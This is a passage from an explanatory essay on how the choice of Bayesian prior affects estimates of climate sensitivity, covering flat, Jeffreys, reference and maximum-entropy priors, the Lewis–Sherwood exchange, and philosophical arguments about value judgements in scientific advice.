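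Lewis (2014) describes the set-up in a critique, *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*. Frame and his colleague Myles Allen used a simple model of the planet's energy balance with two adjustable quantities, S and the rate at which heat mixes down into the ocean. They compared the model with two observed quantities: the twentieth-century warming that scientists attribute to greenhouse gases, and the amount of heat the climate system absorbs per degree of surface warming. They kept these data fixed and tried priors that were flat in different quantities.

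In the 2005 paper, a flat prior on climate sensitivity (S) gave a very high 95% upper limit of 11.6°C, while a flat prior on the feedback parameter gave a low one. A prior that was flat in the two observed quantities gave a limit less than half that from the flat prior on S. Replacing observed warming with the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, gave almost the same curve.

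Their remedy was to choose the prior according to the purpose of the forecast. They recommended a flat prior on S for estimating S, and a flat prior on the transient response for forecasting warming this century. For the second purpose, they reported a range for S of 1.4 to 4.1°C, with a median of 2.4°C, and called the range "objectively determined". They argued that readers of a study expect to learn what it shows about a quantity, assuming nothing was known about that quantity beforehand.

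The rule prevents an analyst from choosing a prior to get a preferred answer, but it can give one event two probabilities. "S is above 6°C" and "|λ| is below 0.67" describe the same state of the world. An adviser who followed the rule would start from 71% if a client asked about S, and from 5% if a client asked about λ. She couldn't believe both figures, and the client's wording wouldn't justify either.

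In 2014 Frame and colleagues published a correction to their paper, acknowledging that they had miscalculated the likelihoods, an error Lewis had pointed out, and misread the dates of an ocean-heat record. The corrections raised the upper limit under the flat prior on S from 11.6 to 14.5°C and left the lower limits unchanged. Frame and colleagues maintained that their central conclusion about priors still stood, and it does, because it concerns the differences between priors. Lewis disputes their further claim that twentieth-century observations can't rule out a high S combined with rapid ocean heat uptake, and has re-estimated S using a prior derived from a formal rule.

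### How the flat prior reached governments

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report (2007) used flat priors on whatever quantity a study was estimating, unless it specified otherwise. It said that the flat prior was already in wide use and made it easier to compare what different data sets implied. It also said that observations constrained the upper end of S only weakly, so the prior influenced the results, and that a flat prior on S generally gave high values more weight than priors drawn more heavily from expert opinion did. A reader who looked only at the chapter's table of estimates might miss these points.

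One estimate shows how much the convention could change a result. In 2006 Piers Forster and Jonathan Gregory estimated λ from year-to-year changes in temperature and in the balance between heat entering and leaving the planet. Their analysis corresponded to an almost flat prior on λ. According to Lewis, the IPCC's 2007 report restated their result with a flat prior on S, which gave a median of 2.4°C and a 95% upper limit of 14.2°C. The IPCC's next report also gave the result on its original basis, with a median of about 1.5°C and an upper limit of about 3.5°C. Although the data were the same, someone planning for the worst plausible warming would have prepared for 14°C based on the 2007 figures and for less than 4°C based on those in the next report.

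### The objection that nobody believes the flat prior

Annan and Hargreaves (2007), in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, argued that estimates intended to support economic and policy analysis have to represent what the scientists making them believe. Rougier similarly demands that experts be ready to defend a prior as a summary of their own judgement. A flat prior on S up to 20°C fails that test unless the scientist thought, before seeing the data, that warming above 6°C was the most likely outcome.

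In a 2011 paper that Curry quotes at length, James Annan and Julia Hargreaves argued that no prior can represent complete ignorance, and that results from a flat prior on S depend heavily on where the analyst cuts the prior off.

Forster and Gregory's estimate of |λ|, 2.3 with a standard error of 0.7, shows why. As S rises towards infinity, |λ| falls towards zero, and the likelihood levels off at about half a percent of its highest value. Under a flat prior, each extra degree at the top of the range therefore adds roughly the same small amount of probability. If doubled carbon dioxide traps 3.7 watts per square metre, a cut-off at 10°C gives a 95% upper limit of 6.9°C, and a cut-off at 20°C gives about 12°C. With no cut-off, the probabilities add up to infinity and the calculation has no answer. An analyst who uses a flat prior so that the prior will have no influence has in effect chosen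 the upper limit by choosing the cut-off.

Annan and Hargreaves also tried two other priors, a Beta distribution that represented reasonable expert opinion and a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long tail that falls off roughly as 1/S², so that very high values remain possible. They concluded that reasonable assumptions put the 95% upper limit close to 4°C and certainly well below 6°C, whereas many published estimates at the time gave S more than a 5% chance of exceeding 6°C. They suggested that the IPCC could reasonably call it "extremely likely" (95% probable) that S was below 4.5°C. The IPCC's 2007 report had given the range from 2 to 4.5°C a probability of more than 66%.

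Annan and Hargreaves didn't think they had found the correct prior. In *uniform prior dead at last* (2009), a post on their blog about the paper's acceptance, Annan called their Cauchy-type prior "fairly pathological and hard to recommend", and said that the choice of prior has no simple solution. They used it to show that even a pessimistic prior did not produce the alarming upper limits in the literature. This is a good way to argue, because if a prior that leans towards high values still leads to a moderate limit, the limit can't be a product of the analyst's optimism.

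The precise figure still depends on the prior, though. In 2020 the same two authors applied a different Cauchy-type prior to Forster and Gregory's estimate and got a 95% upper limit of 5.2°C, which is consistent with "below 6°C" but not with "close to 4°C".

Experts on climate sensitivity have already seen the temperature record, so an analyst who starts from their opinions and then updates on that record may count the same evidence twice. Lewis objects that expert priors tend to perpetuate the existing consensus range. Annan and Hargreaves can reply that this is a reason to build the prior carefully, and that a flat prior on sensitivity doesn't represent anyone's information.

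Curry rejects both sides' probabilities, arguing that scientists know too little about S for any Bayesian analysis to set limits on it. But most of Curry's reasons concern collections of climate-model runs, whose spread need not match the probabilities of real outcomes. These reasons are weaker against an estimate based on measurements of the planet's heat balance, though such an estimate still needs a model to connect year-to-year fluctuations with warming over a century.

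### Priors in estimates that seem to have none

Some published estimates of climate sensitivity appear not to use a prior, and an adviser might turn to them to avoid this dispute. Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, examined several of these estimates and worked out which prior would have produced each one.

They begin with a stopwatch. A man drops a stone from head height, and a colleague times the fall at 0.60 seconds with a watch whose standard error is 0.25 seconds. It is tempting to say that the true time therefore has a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on 0.60, with a 16% chance of being under 0.35 seconds and a 16% chance of being over 0.85. By the law of falling bodies, there would then be a 16% chance that the man is under 60 centimetres tall and a 16% chance that he is over 3.5 metres. (The paper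 prints 4.5 metres, but a stone falls about 3.5 metres in 0.85 seconds.)

The watch provides only a likelihood, and the mistake is to treat that as the posterior. If the colleague starts from the actual distribution of men's heights in Britain, with a mean of 1.75 metres and a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the measurement barely changes that distribution because the watch is so imprecise.

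The shortcut does no harm when the measurement is precise. Annan and Hargreaves give the example of a quantity that an analyst expects to be around 100, give or take 20, and then measures at 74.6 with an error of 0.25. To several digits, the posterior is also 74.6 with an error of 0.25, as the shortcut would suggest. Climate measurements are less precise, like the stopwatch's, so the shortcut can mislead.

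A common way to estimate S from the last ice age has the same flaw. An analyst starts with estimates of how much colder the planet was, say 5 ± 1.5°C, and how much less heat it was receiving, say 9 ± 2 watts per square metre. A computer draws a random value for each, calculates S = 3.7 × cooling / change in heat, and repeats this many times. The analyst then treats the results as a probability distribution for S. With these figures, 90% of the results fall between 1.0 and 3.8°C.

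No prior for S appears in that procedure. But a Bayesian analyst would get the same distribution by combining a flat prior on the amount of cooling with the stated estimate for the change in heat. This implies a prior belief that if S is high, the change in heat during the ice age was probably small. There is no reason to believe this, since S is a general property of the climate and the change in heat belongs to one period. Annan and Hargreaves doubt that anyone would choose such a prior deliberately, and confirm that they didn't when they used the method in 2006.

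A statistician could defend some of these calculations as confidence intervals, which describe how often a procedure would capture the true value if researchers repeated it many times. Annan and Hargreaves accept that this defence can be valid. But it does not cover an adviser who tells a minister that there is a 95% chance that S lies in the interval, because that is a probability statement about S and needs a prior. An adviser who uses one of these methods and reports probabilities therefore has a prior, and may not know what it is.

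Annan and Hargreaves then redid the estimates with three explicit priors. Two were flat, one on S and one on λ, each from 0.37 to 10. The third was a half-Cauchy prior that gave S an even chance of exceeding 5°C. The table gives the ranges, in °C, that contain the middle 90% of the probability for S. For the year-to-year data, the original method was equivalent to a flat prior on λ.

| Evidence | Original method | Flat on λ | Half-Cauchy | Flat on S |
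|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last ice age | 1.0–3.8 | 0.5–3.0 | 1.0–3.8 | 1.0–4.2 |
| Warming since the 19th century | 1.1–4.5 | 1.0–3.1 | 1.1–5.0 | 1.2–6.3 |
| Year-to-year changes | 1.1–3.2 | 1.1–3.2 | 1.2–5.2 | 1.2–6.9 |

The original methods perform fairly well, and for the ice age they give the same result as the half-Cauchy prior. The estimates differ mostly in their upper limits. With the data on recent warming, the lower limits differ by 0.2°C and the upper limits by 3.2°C. The imbalance is even greater with the year-to-year data. The ice-age estimates are a partial exception, because the flat prior on λ halves the lower limit.

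The reciprocal relation between S and λ explains most of this. In the simple formula S = 4/|λ|, a planet with S = 1 sheds 4 watts per degree and a planet with S = 2 sheds 2, a difference that instruments can detect. Planets with S = 6 and S = 12 shed 0.67 and 0.33 watts per degree, and an estimate with an error of 0.7 barely distinguishes them. The prior then determines their relative probabilities, as it did for the river with no recorded floods.

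### What more evidence did

Annan and Hargreaves deliberately used simple models and one kind of evidence at a time. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) is much larger and combines three kinds of evidence: studies of the physical processes that amplify or dampen warming, the temperature record since the nineteenth century, and evidence about past cold and warm climates. Annan and Hargreaves were among its 25 authors.

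The assessment treats λ as the sum of six feedbacks, including the effects of warming on clouds and of melting snow and ice on how much sunlight the surface reflects. Sherwood and colleagues put a flat prior on each feedback in their main calculation, the "baseline", and assumed that learning about one feedback would reveal nothing about the others. This amounts to a flat prior on λ, and therefore a prior on S that declines at high values. They chose this prior because earlier studies of individual feedbacks had implicitly made the same assumption. Replacing the flat priors with broad bell curves made almost no difference, because the evidence rules out the values where the two differ.

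Critics could say that this prior makes high sensitivity improbable from the outset. To test this, Sherwood and colleagues repeated the calculation with a prior that was roughly flat on S up to 20°C. Such a prior is hard to set up because many different combinations of beliefs about the six feedbacks produce it. All of them give a lot of weight to cases in which the feedbacks happen to add up to a small negative number. It isn't obvious why anyone who had considered clouds and snow separately would expect that.

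The middle 66% of the probability lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C in the baseline and between 2.8 and 4.5°C with the flat prior on S. The table gives further results, including some for which Sherwood and colleagues left out the evidence about physical processes.

| Evidence | Prior | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | Baseline | 2.3°C | 3.1°C | 4.7°C |
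| All three kinds | Flat on S | 2.4°C | 3.5°C | 5.7°C |
| Without process studies | Baseline | 2.0°C | 3.1°C | 5.2°C |
| Without process studies | Flat on S | 2.3°C | 3.7°C | 6.9°C |

Changing the prior moves the 95th percentile by 1.7°C without the process studies and by 1.0°C with them. The 5th percentile moves by 0.3°C without them and 0.1°C with them. The added evidence reduces the prior's influence, as it did with the dam, but the choice of prior still affects the top of the range much more than the bottom.

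The warming since the nineteenth century is the strongest evidence against low values, and the climate of the last ice age is the strongest evidence against high ones. Without any evidence from past climates, the baseline's 95th percentile rises to 6.4°C. The upper limit therefore depends heavily on indirect reconstructions of the ice-age climate.

Sherwood and colleagues also reported how far the results moved under tests they considered plausible, which included leaving out some of the evidence and changing the prior. Across these tests the 66% range stayed within 2.3–4.5°C and the 90% range within 2.0–5.7°C. Both lower limits come from leaving out the historical temperature record, and both upper limits come from the flat prior on S, which raised the top of the range more than leaving out any single body of evidence did in these tests. Analysts also make choices about evidence and models,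 and two members of the team have since written about how to handle those choices.

An adviser could tell a government that S is very probably above 2°C without mentioning a prior, because the calculation supports that statement with either prior. She could say almost as freely that S is probably between 2.5 and 4.5°C. The chance that S exceeds 4.5°C depends more on the prior. It is somewhat over 5% in the baseline and about 17% with the flat prior on S, so if she quotes either figure, she ought to name the prior behind it.

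She could leave out the higher figure if she agreed with Annan and Hargreaves that a flat prior on S is unreasonable. There is a good case for that, because the results depend so much on where the prior is cut off. But Sherwood and colleagues kept the flat prior in their set of plausible tests, even though its two leading critics were co-authors, so it would be too strong to claim that no competent scientist would count it.

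The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, gave S a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C, meaning a probability of at least 90%. It assigned high confidence to the lower limit but only medium confidence to the upper one, which lies between the 4.7°C and 5.7°C that Sherwood and colleagues obtained from their two priors. A government can see from these confidence levels that the upper limit is less secure, but not how much of that insecurity comes from the choice of prior.

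## Is there a prior that nobody has to choose?

Statisticians have proposed several rules for objective priors. Each rule removes some of the analyst's freedom, but she still has to make choices before she can apply it. If a rule fixed the prior without those choices, an adviser could hardly be accused of slipping her own judgement into the answer. Two advisers with the same data would reach the same posterior, and a council could have someone check the arithmetic.

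### Equal weight for every possibility

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should give them all the same probability. It works well for a die, whose faces are interchangeable. But it can give conflicting probabilities when a quantity varies continuously, as the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed with a set of paradoxes in the nineteenth century. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen later restated the problem using the example of a cube factory.

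A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot, and nobody knows anything else about it. If every length is equally probable, the probability that the next cube has a side shorter than half a foot is 1/2. But the faces have areas of up to 1 square foot, and a cube with a side under half a foot has faces under a quarter of a square foot. If every area is equally probable, the probability is 1/4. By the same reasoning about volumes, it is 1/8.

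The flat priors on S and on λ disagree for the same reason. An engineer who knew that the machine cut its material to random lengths could justify answering 1/2, but she would be relying on her knowledge of the machine rather than on indifference.

### Jeffreys priors

The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule in 1946 that gives the same answer in lengths, areas and volumes. For a single unknown quantity θ, it is:

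prior(θ) ∝ √I(θ), where I(θ) = −E[∂² log p(x | θ) / ∂θ²]

Here p(x | θ) is the probability of data x if the true value is θ, and E is the average over possible data. The Fisher information, I(θ), measures how precisely the data would be expected to determine θ if θ were the true value. The prior therefore gives more weight to values that the experiment could measure well.

Suppose a second analyst works with φ, another measure of the same thing, such as area instead of length. The Fisher information becomes I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², so its square root is multiplied by |dθ/dφ|. Changing the variable from θ to φ multiplies any probability density by the same factor, so both analysts give every event the same probability.

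To apply the rule to the cubes, we have to know how the analyst will measure them. If she uses a ruler whose typical error is the same for every cube, I is constant in length, so the prior is flat in length and the answer is 1/2 whichever variable she calculates with. If she instead weighs equally dense cubes on scales with a constant error, the prior is flat in volume and the answer is 1/8, even though the factory is the same.

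The Jeffreys prior for the town's flood risk also depends on when the clerk planned to stop keeping records. For a record of fixed length, the prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5). Suppose the town has a hundred years without a flood, followed by one flood year. If the clerk planned to keep records for 101 years, the estimated chance of a flood next year is 1.47%. If the clerk planned to stop at the first flood, the Fisher information is I(p) = 1 / (p²(1 − p)), which changes the prior, and the same record gives 0.99%. The clerk's plans are not evidence about the river, so it's hard to see the Jeffreys prior as anyone's belief about it. Defenders of the rule usually accept this and treat the prior as a mathematical weight that lets the data influence the result as much as possible.

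### Reference priors

In 1979 the Spanish statistician José Bernardo made that aim precise. His method, which *Reference priors for high energy physics* (2010) sets out, starts from the information that an experiment is expected to supply:

expected information = E[log(posterior(θ) / prior(θ))]

The expected information from an experiment is larger when the data are likely to move the posterior further from the prior. If researchers could repeat the experiment for ever, they would learn the parameter θ exactly, so the limit of the expected information as repetitions increase represents all the information missing at the start. *The formal definition of reference priors* (2009) explains that a reference prior maximises this missing information among the priors compatible with the analyst's assumptions about θ.

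*Discussion of "Objective Priors"* (2011) notes that maximising information over a finite number of imaginary repetitions can produce a prior that puts all its probability on a few separate values. When there is one unknown quantity and the statistical model is well behaved, the reference prior is the Jeffreys prior. According to the same discussion, a family of other information measures also leads to the Jeffreys prior. This counts in favour of the reference prior, because an analyst who disputed Bernardo's measure of information would often end up with the same prior.

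Most policy problems have several unknown quantities, and the agreement then no longer holds. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (2022) says the Jeffreys prior is well known to have deficiencies in such models. Ghosh shows in *Objective Priors* (2011) that this prior no longer maximises the expected information once the unknowns include "nuisance" quantities, which affect the data but aren't what the analyst wants to know. The analyst has to choose which quantity is of interest, and a different choice can give a different prior. Estimates of climate sensitivity involve many nuisance quantities, including the cooling effect of air pollution.

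### Maximum entropy

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule for people who know a few facts about a quantity but not its distribution. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p_j log p_j, which is highest when the probabilities are all equal. Jaynes recommended the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the facts, because any other would assume something extra. If no facts are known, the rule makes all the probabilities equal, as the principle of indifference does.

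The maximum entropy rule could turn a set of climate scenarios, which modellers often publish without probabilities, into a forecast. Suppose the scenarios lead to 2, 3 and 4°C of warming, and the analyst is confident only that the average should be 2.8°C. The rule gives them probabilities of 44%, 32% and 24%. If a colleague adds a 5°C scenario and keeps the same average, the probabilities become 50%, 27%, 15% and 8%, so adding a worse scenario has made the mildest one more probable. Both sets of probabilities follow from the rule, but someone had to supply the average and decide which scenarios to list.

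### A test on climate sensitivity

In 2022 Lewis, an independent researcher, re-estimated S with a Jeffreys prior, using almost the same equations as the 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues. His median was 2.16°C, against 3.1°C in the assessment. His middle 66% range was 1.75 to 2.7°C, and his middle 90% range was 1.55 to 3.2°C. A government that accepted his median would expect about a third less warming from the same emissions.

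Because an objective prior depends on the kind of evidence, Lewis computed a single prior for all the evidence together. Updating on one kind at a time, each with its own prior, could have made the result depend on the order. He also replaced the assessment's method of calculating likelihoods, which he considered invalid, and then revised many of its inputs. Lewis (2025), in *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”*, shows how the estimate moved as he added each change to the ones before:

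| Cumulative change | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 baseline | 2.3°C | 3.1°C | 4.7°C |
| Jeffreys prior and new likelihoods | 2.3°C | 3.23°C | 5.05°C |
| Heat trapped by doubled carbon dioxide, and related scaling | 1.95°C | 2.82°C | 4.35°C |
| IPCC figures for recent warming and its causes, except air pollution | 1.85°C | 2.64°C | 4.1°C |
| Past cold and warm climates | 1.65°C | 2.36°C | 3.65°C |
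| Feedbacks, mainly from clouds | 1.55°C | 2.19°C | 3.3°C |
| Air pollution and the pattern of ocean warming | 1.55°C | 2.16°C | 3.2°C |

The second row combines two changes, which Lewis's *Final response to the Editor* (2025) separates. With the new likelihoods, the 90% range was 2.25 to 4.85°C under the assessment's own prior and 2.3 to 5.05°C under the objective Jeffreys prior. The change of prior raised the upper limit by 0.2°C, and the revised inputs then lowered it by 1.85°C. The revised inputs also caused all of the fall in the median.

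This comparison used the assessment's original inputs, so we can't infer from it exactly how much the prior matters after the revisions. The contribution of each input also depends on the order in which Lewis changed them. But it's clear enough that his estimate is low because of the inputs, and that the prior raised it slightly.

The prior had little effect partly because the assessment's flat prior on λ was already close to the Jeffreys prior for two of the three kinds of evidence. Results differ much more when the evidence is weaker and an objective prior is compared with one that is flat on S. With the 2020 inputs and only the temperature record since the nineteenth century, the flat prior on S gave a median of 8.5°C and a 95th percentile of 18.6°C. Lewis got 4.2°C and 13.7°C with an objective prior, even though his corrected likelihoods gave more support to high values.

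### The exchange with Sherwood and Forest

Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, trace some disputes about priors to a disagreement about what a probability is. It could be "what someone really expects and would bet big money on", or the output of a calculation that holds only under chosen assumptions. They argue that the first is more useful for decisions. A bettor has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and they complain that individual studies tend to leave this out because there's no objective way to quantify it. Where several approaches are defensible, they would average the results. To them, arguments for a "neutral" prior seem to belong with the second kind of probability.

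Lewis replied that scientific ranges have to be calibrated, meaning that over many uses a 90% range should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Objective priors, unlike subjective ones, are designed to come close to this. The difference matters most when the data are too weak to outweigh the prior. He also thinks that priors based on scientists' expectations count evidence twice, so he would let a prior rule out little beyond negative values of S and values above about 20°C.

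Sherwood replied to the draft of Lewis's *Comment on "Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* (2025) in the journal's public discussion in May 2025. He wrote that most Bayesian statisticians don't favour objective priors, and that the main effect of the Jeffreys prior was to make S look better known than it is. He was mistaken about that effect, since the prior widened the range for S.

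His criticism of the inputs is stronger. He objected that Lewis had adopted the IPCC's newer figures where they lowered S, but not where they would have raised it, as with air pollution. Lewis answered that the disputed revisions hardly mattered, since over 80% of the fall in the median remains if he restores the assessment's figures for clouds, air pollution and the pattern of ocean warming.

The largest step in the table is also disputed. For two of the three kinds of evidence, Lewis applied a factor of 0.86 to the heat trapped by doubled carbon dioxide, to match how climate modellers estimate feedbacks. Sherwood said that this made the analysis inconsistent. Lewis quoted the assessment's definition of S to argue that it removed an inconsistency. This dispute is about physics, so no rule for choosing priors could settle it.

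### Realistic beliefs or reliable ranges

The statistician Andrew Gelman rejects the distinction between objective and subjective priors. In the blog post *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), he calls a prior a model of the world that encodes information, and sees no reason to expect the Jeffreys prior to be a good one in any particular case. A commenter on the post described some information that a prior for S might encode. The whole greenhouse effect warms the planet by about 33°C, so 10°C from one doubling of carbon dioxide seems implausibly high. A value near zero is also implausible, because feedbacks that cancelled the warming would remove their own cause. Another commenter suggested turning this into a bell curve centred on 4°C and cut off at 0 and 20°C. An analyst who uses a formula instead of such knowledge has made a choice, and ought to be able to defend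 it.

Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist and co-author of the 2020 assessment, says that anyone can see an explicit subjective prior, change it and work out the consequences. He says objective methods tend to produce priors that nobody would have proposed before the calculation (quoted in the blog post *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate*, 2025).

In the stopwatch example, the Jeffreys prior for a watch with a constant error is flat in time, so it gives the result that Annan and Hargreaves ridiculed, a 16% chance that the man is under 60 centimetres tall. The range is well calibrated, because over many timings such ranges would contain the true height as often as they should, but it is still a foolish thing to believe about a grown man. An objectivist can reply that statistics on men's heights are evidence and should go into the likelihood along with the watch reading. That solves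 the problem here, but only because someone decided that this man was a typical member of the population in the statistics.

The objectivist's best argument is that calibration protects whoever receives the advice. A government hears from hundreds of experts and can't examine what each of them believed beforehand. If the experts' 95% ranges are calibrated, about 95% of those ranges will contain the truth, whether the experts are pessimists or optimists. A subjective prior doesn't protect the government in this way from an expert whose expectations are badly off.

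For rare events, though, the Jeffreys prior can miss this target by a wide margin. Suppose the river's true annual chance of flooding is 2%. A century then has a 13% chance of passing without a flood, and after such a century the prior gives a 95% upper limit of 1.9%, which is too low. The limit therefore fails 13% of the time instead of 5%. The flat prior's limit, 2.9%, would have been high enough. The match is usually better for continuous measurements like those used to estimate S.

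Calibration also depends on having the right model and inputs. The 66% range in the 2020 assessment runs from 2.6 to 3.9°C and Lewis's runs from 1.75 to 2.7°C, so they overlap by only a tenth of a degree. A government has to decide whose inputs to trust before it can make much use of either range. *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* quotes Lewis as saying that his method of combining the evidence is objective, but his choice of evidence is not.

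### How the estimate reached a government report

On July 29, 2025, the US Department of Energy published a review of the effects of greenhouse gases on the American climate. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had assembled the five scientists who wrote it, according to the department's *Climate* (2025) page. One of them, Judith Curry, listed among the report's highlights the "prominent discussion" of Lewis's latest work in the chapter on climate sensitivity (Curry, 2025).

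*The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* quotes a passage from the report which says that Lewis raised concerns about the 2020 assessment, including methodological errors, outdated inputs and "use of subjective Bayesian priors". The passage then says that his analysis found S to be much lower and better constrained, with a median of 2.2°C and a 90% range of 1.6 to 3.2°C. It attributes these figures to Lewis without adopting them. An official who read only this passage could easily conclude that subjective priors had inflated the earlier estimate, when replacing the prior had raised the estimate.

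## If evidence and models are chosen too, what is special about the prior?

Lewis's estimate of climate sensitivity was about a third lower than the 2020 assessment's because he used different evidence. His prior slightly raised it. The strongest objection to the case against subjective priors starts from examples like this one. Scientists choose which measurements to trust and which model to interpret them with, just as they choose a prior. If choosing the prior stops a conclusion from being a scientific finding, choosing the data or the model should too, and an adviser would have almost no findings left to report.

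### Two readings of the ice age

Marvel and Webb (2025), who both worked on the 2020 assessment, show in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* how much the choice of evidence alone can matter. They keep the same flat prior on the feedback parameter λ, from −10 to 10, and the same simple model of the planet's heat balance. They change only the figures for the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago.

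These figures are the amount of cooling and the reduction in heat caused by large ice sheets and low greenhouse gas levels. One pair comes from the 2020 assessment, whose team applied its judgement to a review of the literature. The other comes from a temperature reconstruction that Tierney and colleagues published the same year.

| Source of the figures | Cooling (95% range) | Reduction in heat, watts per square metre | Most likely size of λ | 5–95% range for S |
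|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 assessment | 5°C (3–7) | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.17–3.69°C |
| Tierney and colleagues | 6.1°C (5.7–6.5) | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.61–4.72°C |

The most likely values of λ correspond to an S of about 2.4°C in the first row and 3.6°C in the second. The lower limits differ by 1.4°C and the upper limits by 1.0°C. When Annan and Hargreaves tried three explicit priors on similar ice-age evidence, the lower limit varied by 0.5°C and the upper limit by 1.2°C. So for this period, the choice of evidence can matter about as much as the choice of prior, and it matters more for the lower limit.

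The two readings don't have equal standing, because the assessment drew on many studies and the reconstruction is a single study. Marvel and Webb also warn that the reconstruction may be too cold and may understate the uncertainty, because its prior comes from one climate model. This weakens the demonstration a little but helps the objection, since the "evidence" in the second row already depends on someone's prior.

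### Where the judgements enter

Marvel and Webb find that an analyst can't avoid making subjective decisions when she collects evidence, chooses a model to interpret it, and sets priors on the quantities in that model.

Collecting evidence takes judgement because published studies disagree by more than their stated errors would suggest. The analyst can get different estimates from the same literature depending on how she interprets it. If she assumes that all the studies of ice-age cooling would agree had they been carried out perfectly, the cooling is 90% likely to lie between 4.5 and 4.8°C. If she allows for differences of method that the stated errors leave out, the range becomes 4.8 to 5.9°C. If she makes the same allowance but starts from Tierney and colleagues' result, it becomes 5.6 to 6.2°C.

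The choice of model matters because the planet may respond differently to cooling and warming. The simple model assumes that the feedback, λ, was the same in the ice age as it will be in a warmer future. Another model adds a quantity, α, for how much the feedback changes with each degree of cooling. If α is 0.1, the feedback differs by 0.5 watts per square metre per degree when the planet is 5°C colder. Ice-age data can't separate λ from α, because many pairs of values fit the data equally well.

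The same difficulty affects estimates from modern warming. The oceans have so far warmed in a geographical pattern that probably differs from the eventual one. If the analyst ignores this difference, the most likely size of λ is 1.53, which implies an S of about 2.6°C. If the analyst adjusts for it as the 2020 assessment did, the most likely size is 1.0, which implies an S of 4.0°C. Marvel and Webb caution that this adjustment may be too big because it came from the data set that produces the largest effect.

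Making the model more realistic also means choosing more priors, because each addition needs one. With flat priors on both λ and α, the ice-age evidence constrains climate sensitivity so weakly that negative values get a higher probability than most scientists would find credible. The assessment avoided this by using a bell-curve prior for α, centred on 0.1 and based on the published literature.

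During the journal's open review, John Eyre objected to the word "subjective", arguing that most of these judgements are objective because scientists share and criticise them. Marvel and Webb replied that experts should share and criticise judgements, but that doing so doesn't make a judgement about an uncertain quantity objective. Experts with equal access to the literature still disagree, and in Marvel and Webb's experience ego, rivalry and politics play a part. Eyre's standard also wouldn't make the prior a special case, because scientists have criticised the flat prior on S in print for two decades, which is more scrutiny than most data sets get.

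### Does reporting a probability avoid the problem?

All these judgements concern what is true. According to an older argument, scientists must also make moral judgements. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

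Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. The argument challenges the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants it for children and a vet wants it for pet monkeys. The evidence may be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so the laboratory can't serve both clients by declaring the batch safe or unsafe. It should give them the probability that the batch is safe and let each decide whether to use it.

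This division of labour is attractive, but it depends on the laboratory having a probability to give. Suppose the laboratory tests 1,000 vials and finds live virus in none of them. The vet will use the vaccine if the chance that the next vial is contaminated is below 1 in 100, and the physician if it is below 1 in 5,000. By the same arithmetic as for 1,000 years without a flood, the flat prior gives about 1 in 1,000, Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 1 in 2,000 and Beta(0.1, 0.9) gives 1 in 10,000. The vet can go ahead whichever of these priors the laboratory uses. The physician can go ahead only with the third, so by choosing a prior the laboratory has in effect made her decision, although it has accepted no hypothesis.

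Jeffrey admitted that the proposal needs a satisfactory theory of probability, and that this might be fatal to it. One candidate was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory, in which logic determines the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. But Jeffrey points out in a footnote that anyone who uses the theory must first choose one of many possible functions for calculating the probability. Carnap described this choice, which amounts to choosing a prior, as a practical decision.

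Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and needs to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, including hypotheses about probabilities. Someone can be 70% confident of rain without first accepting a claim about her own confidence, so Jeffrey seems to be right about private belief, but an adviser has to put something in writing.

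Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for advisers. She generalises his assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results, and appeals to the difference between private and public decisions. The IPCC's vocabulary illustrates how the form of a report can force a judgement. A scientist whose confidence is somewhere between 85 and 95% has to choose between "likely" (at least 66%) and "very likely" (at least 90%), and she could reasonably consider whether a false alarm or false reassurance would harm a government more.

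Values can also enter long before anyone writes a report. Parker and Winsberg (2018), in *Values and evidence*, note that scientists often use a computer model in place of background knowledge to calculate how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The model's strengths depend on what its builders thought important. For instance, a centre that put most of its effort into European rainfall might model African drought less reliably. Parker and Winsberg argue that such priorities can influence the conclusions and that correcting for this is often infeasible, but they don't think it makes wishful thinking especially likely. The size of the effect is disputed. Parker (2014), in *Values and uncertainties in climate prediction, revisited*, had earlier argued that Winsberg exaggerated the influence of social values on estimates of uncertainty about the climate, though she didn't think her objections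 completely defeated his argument.

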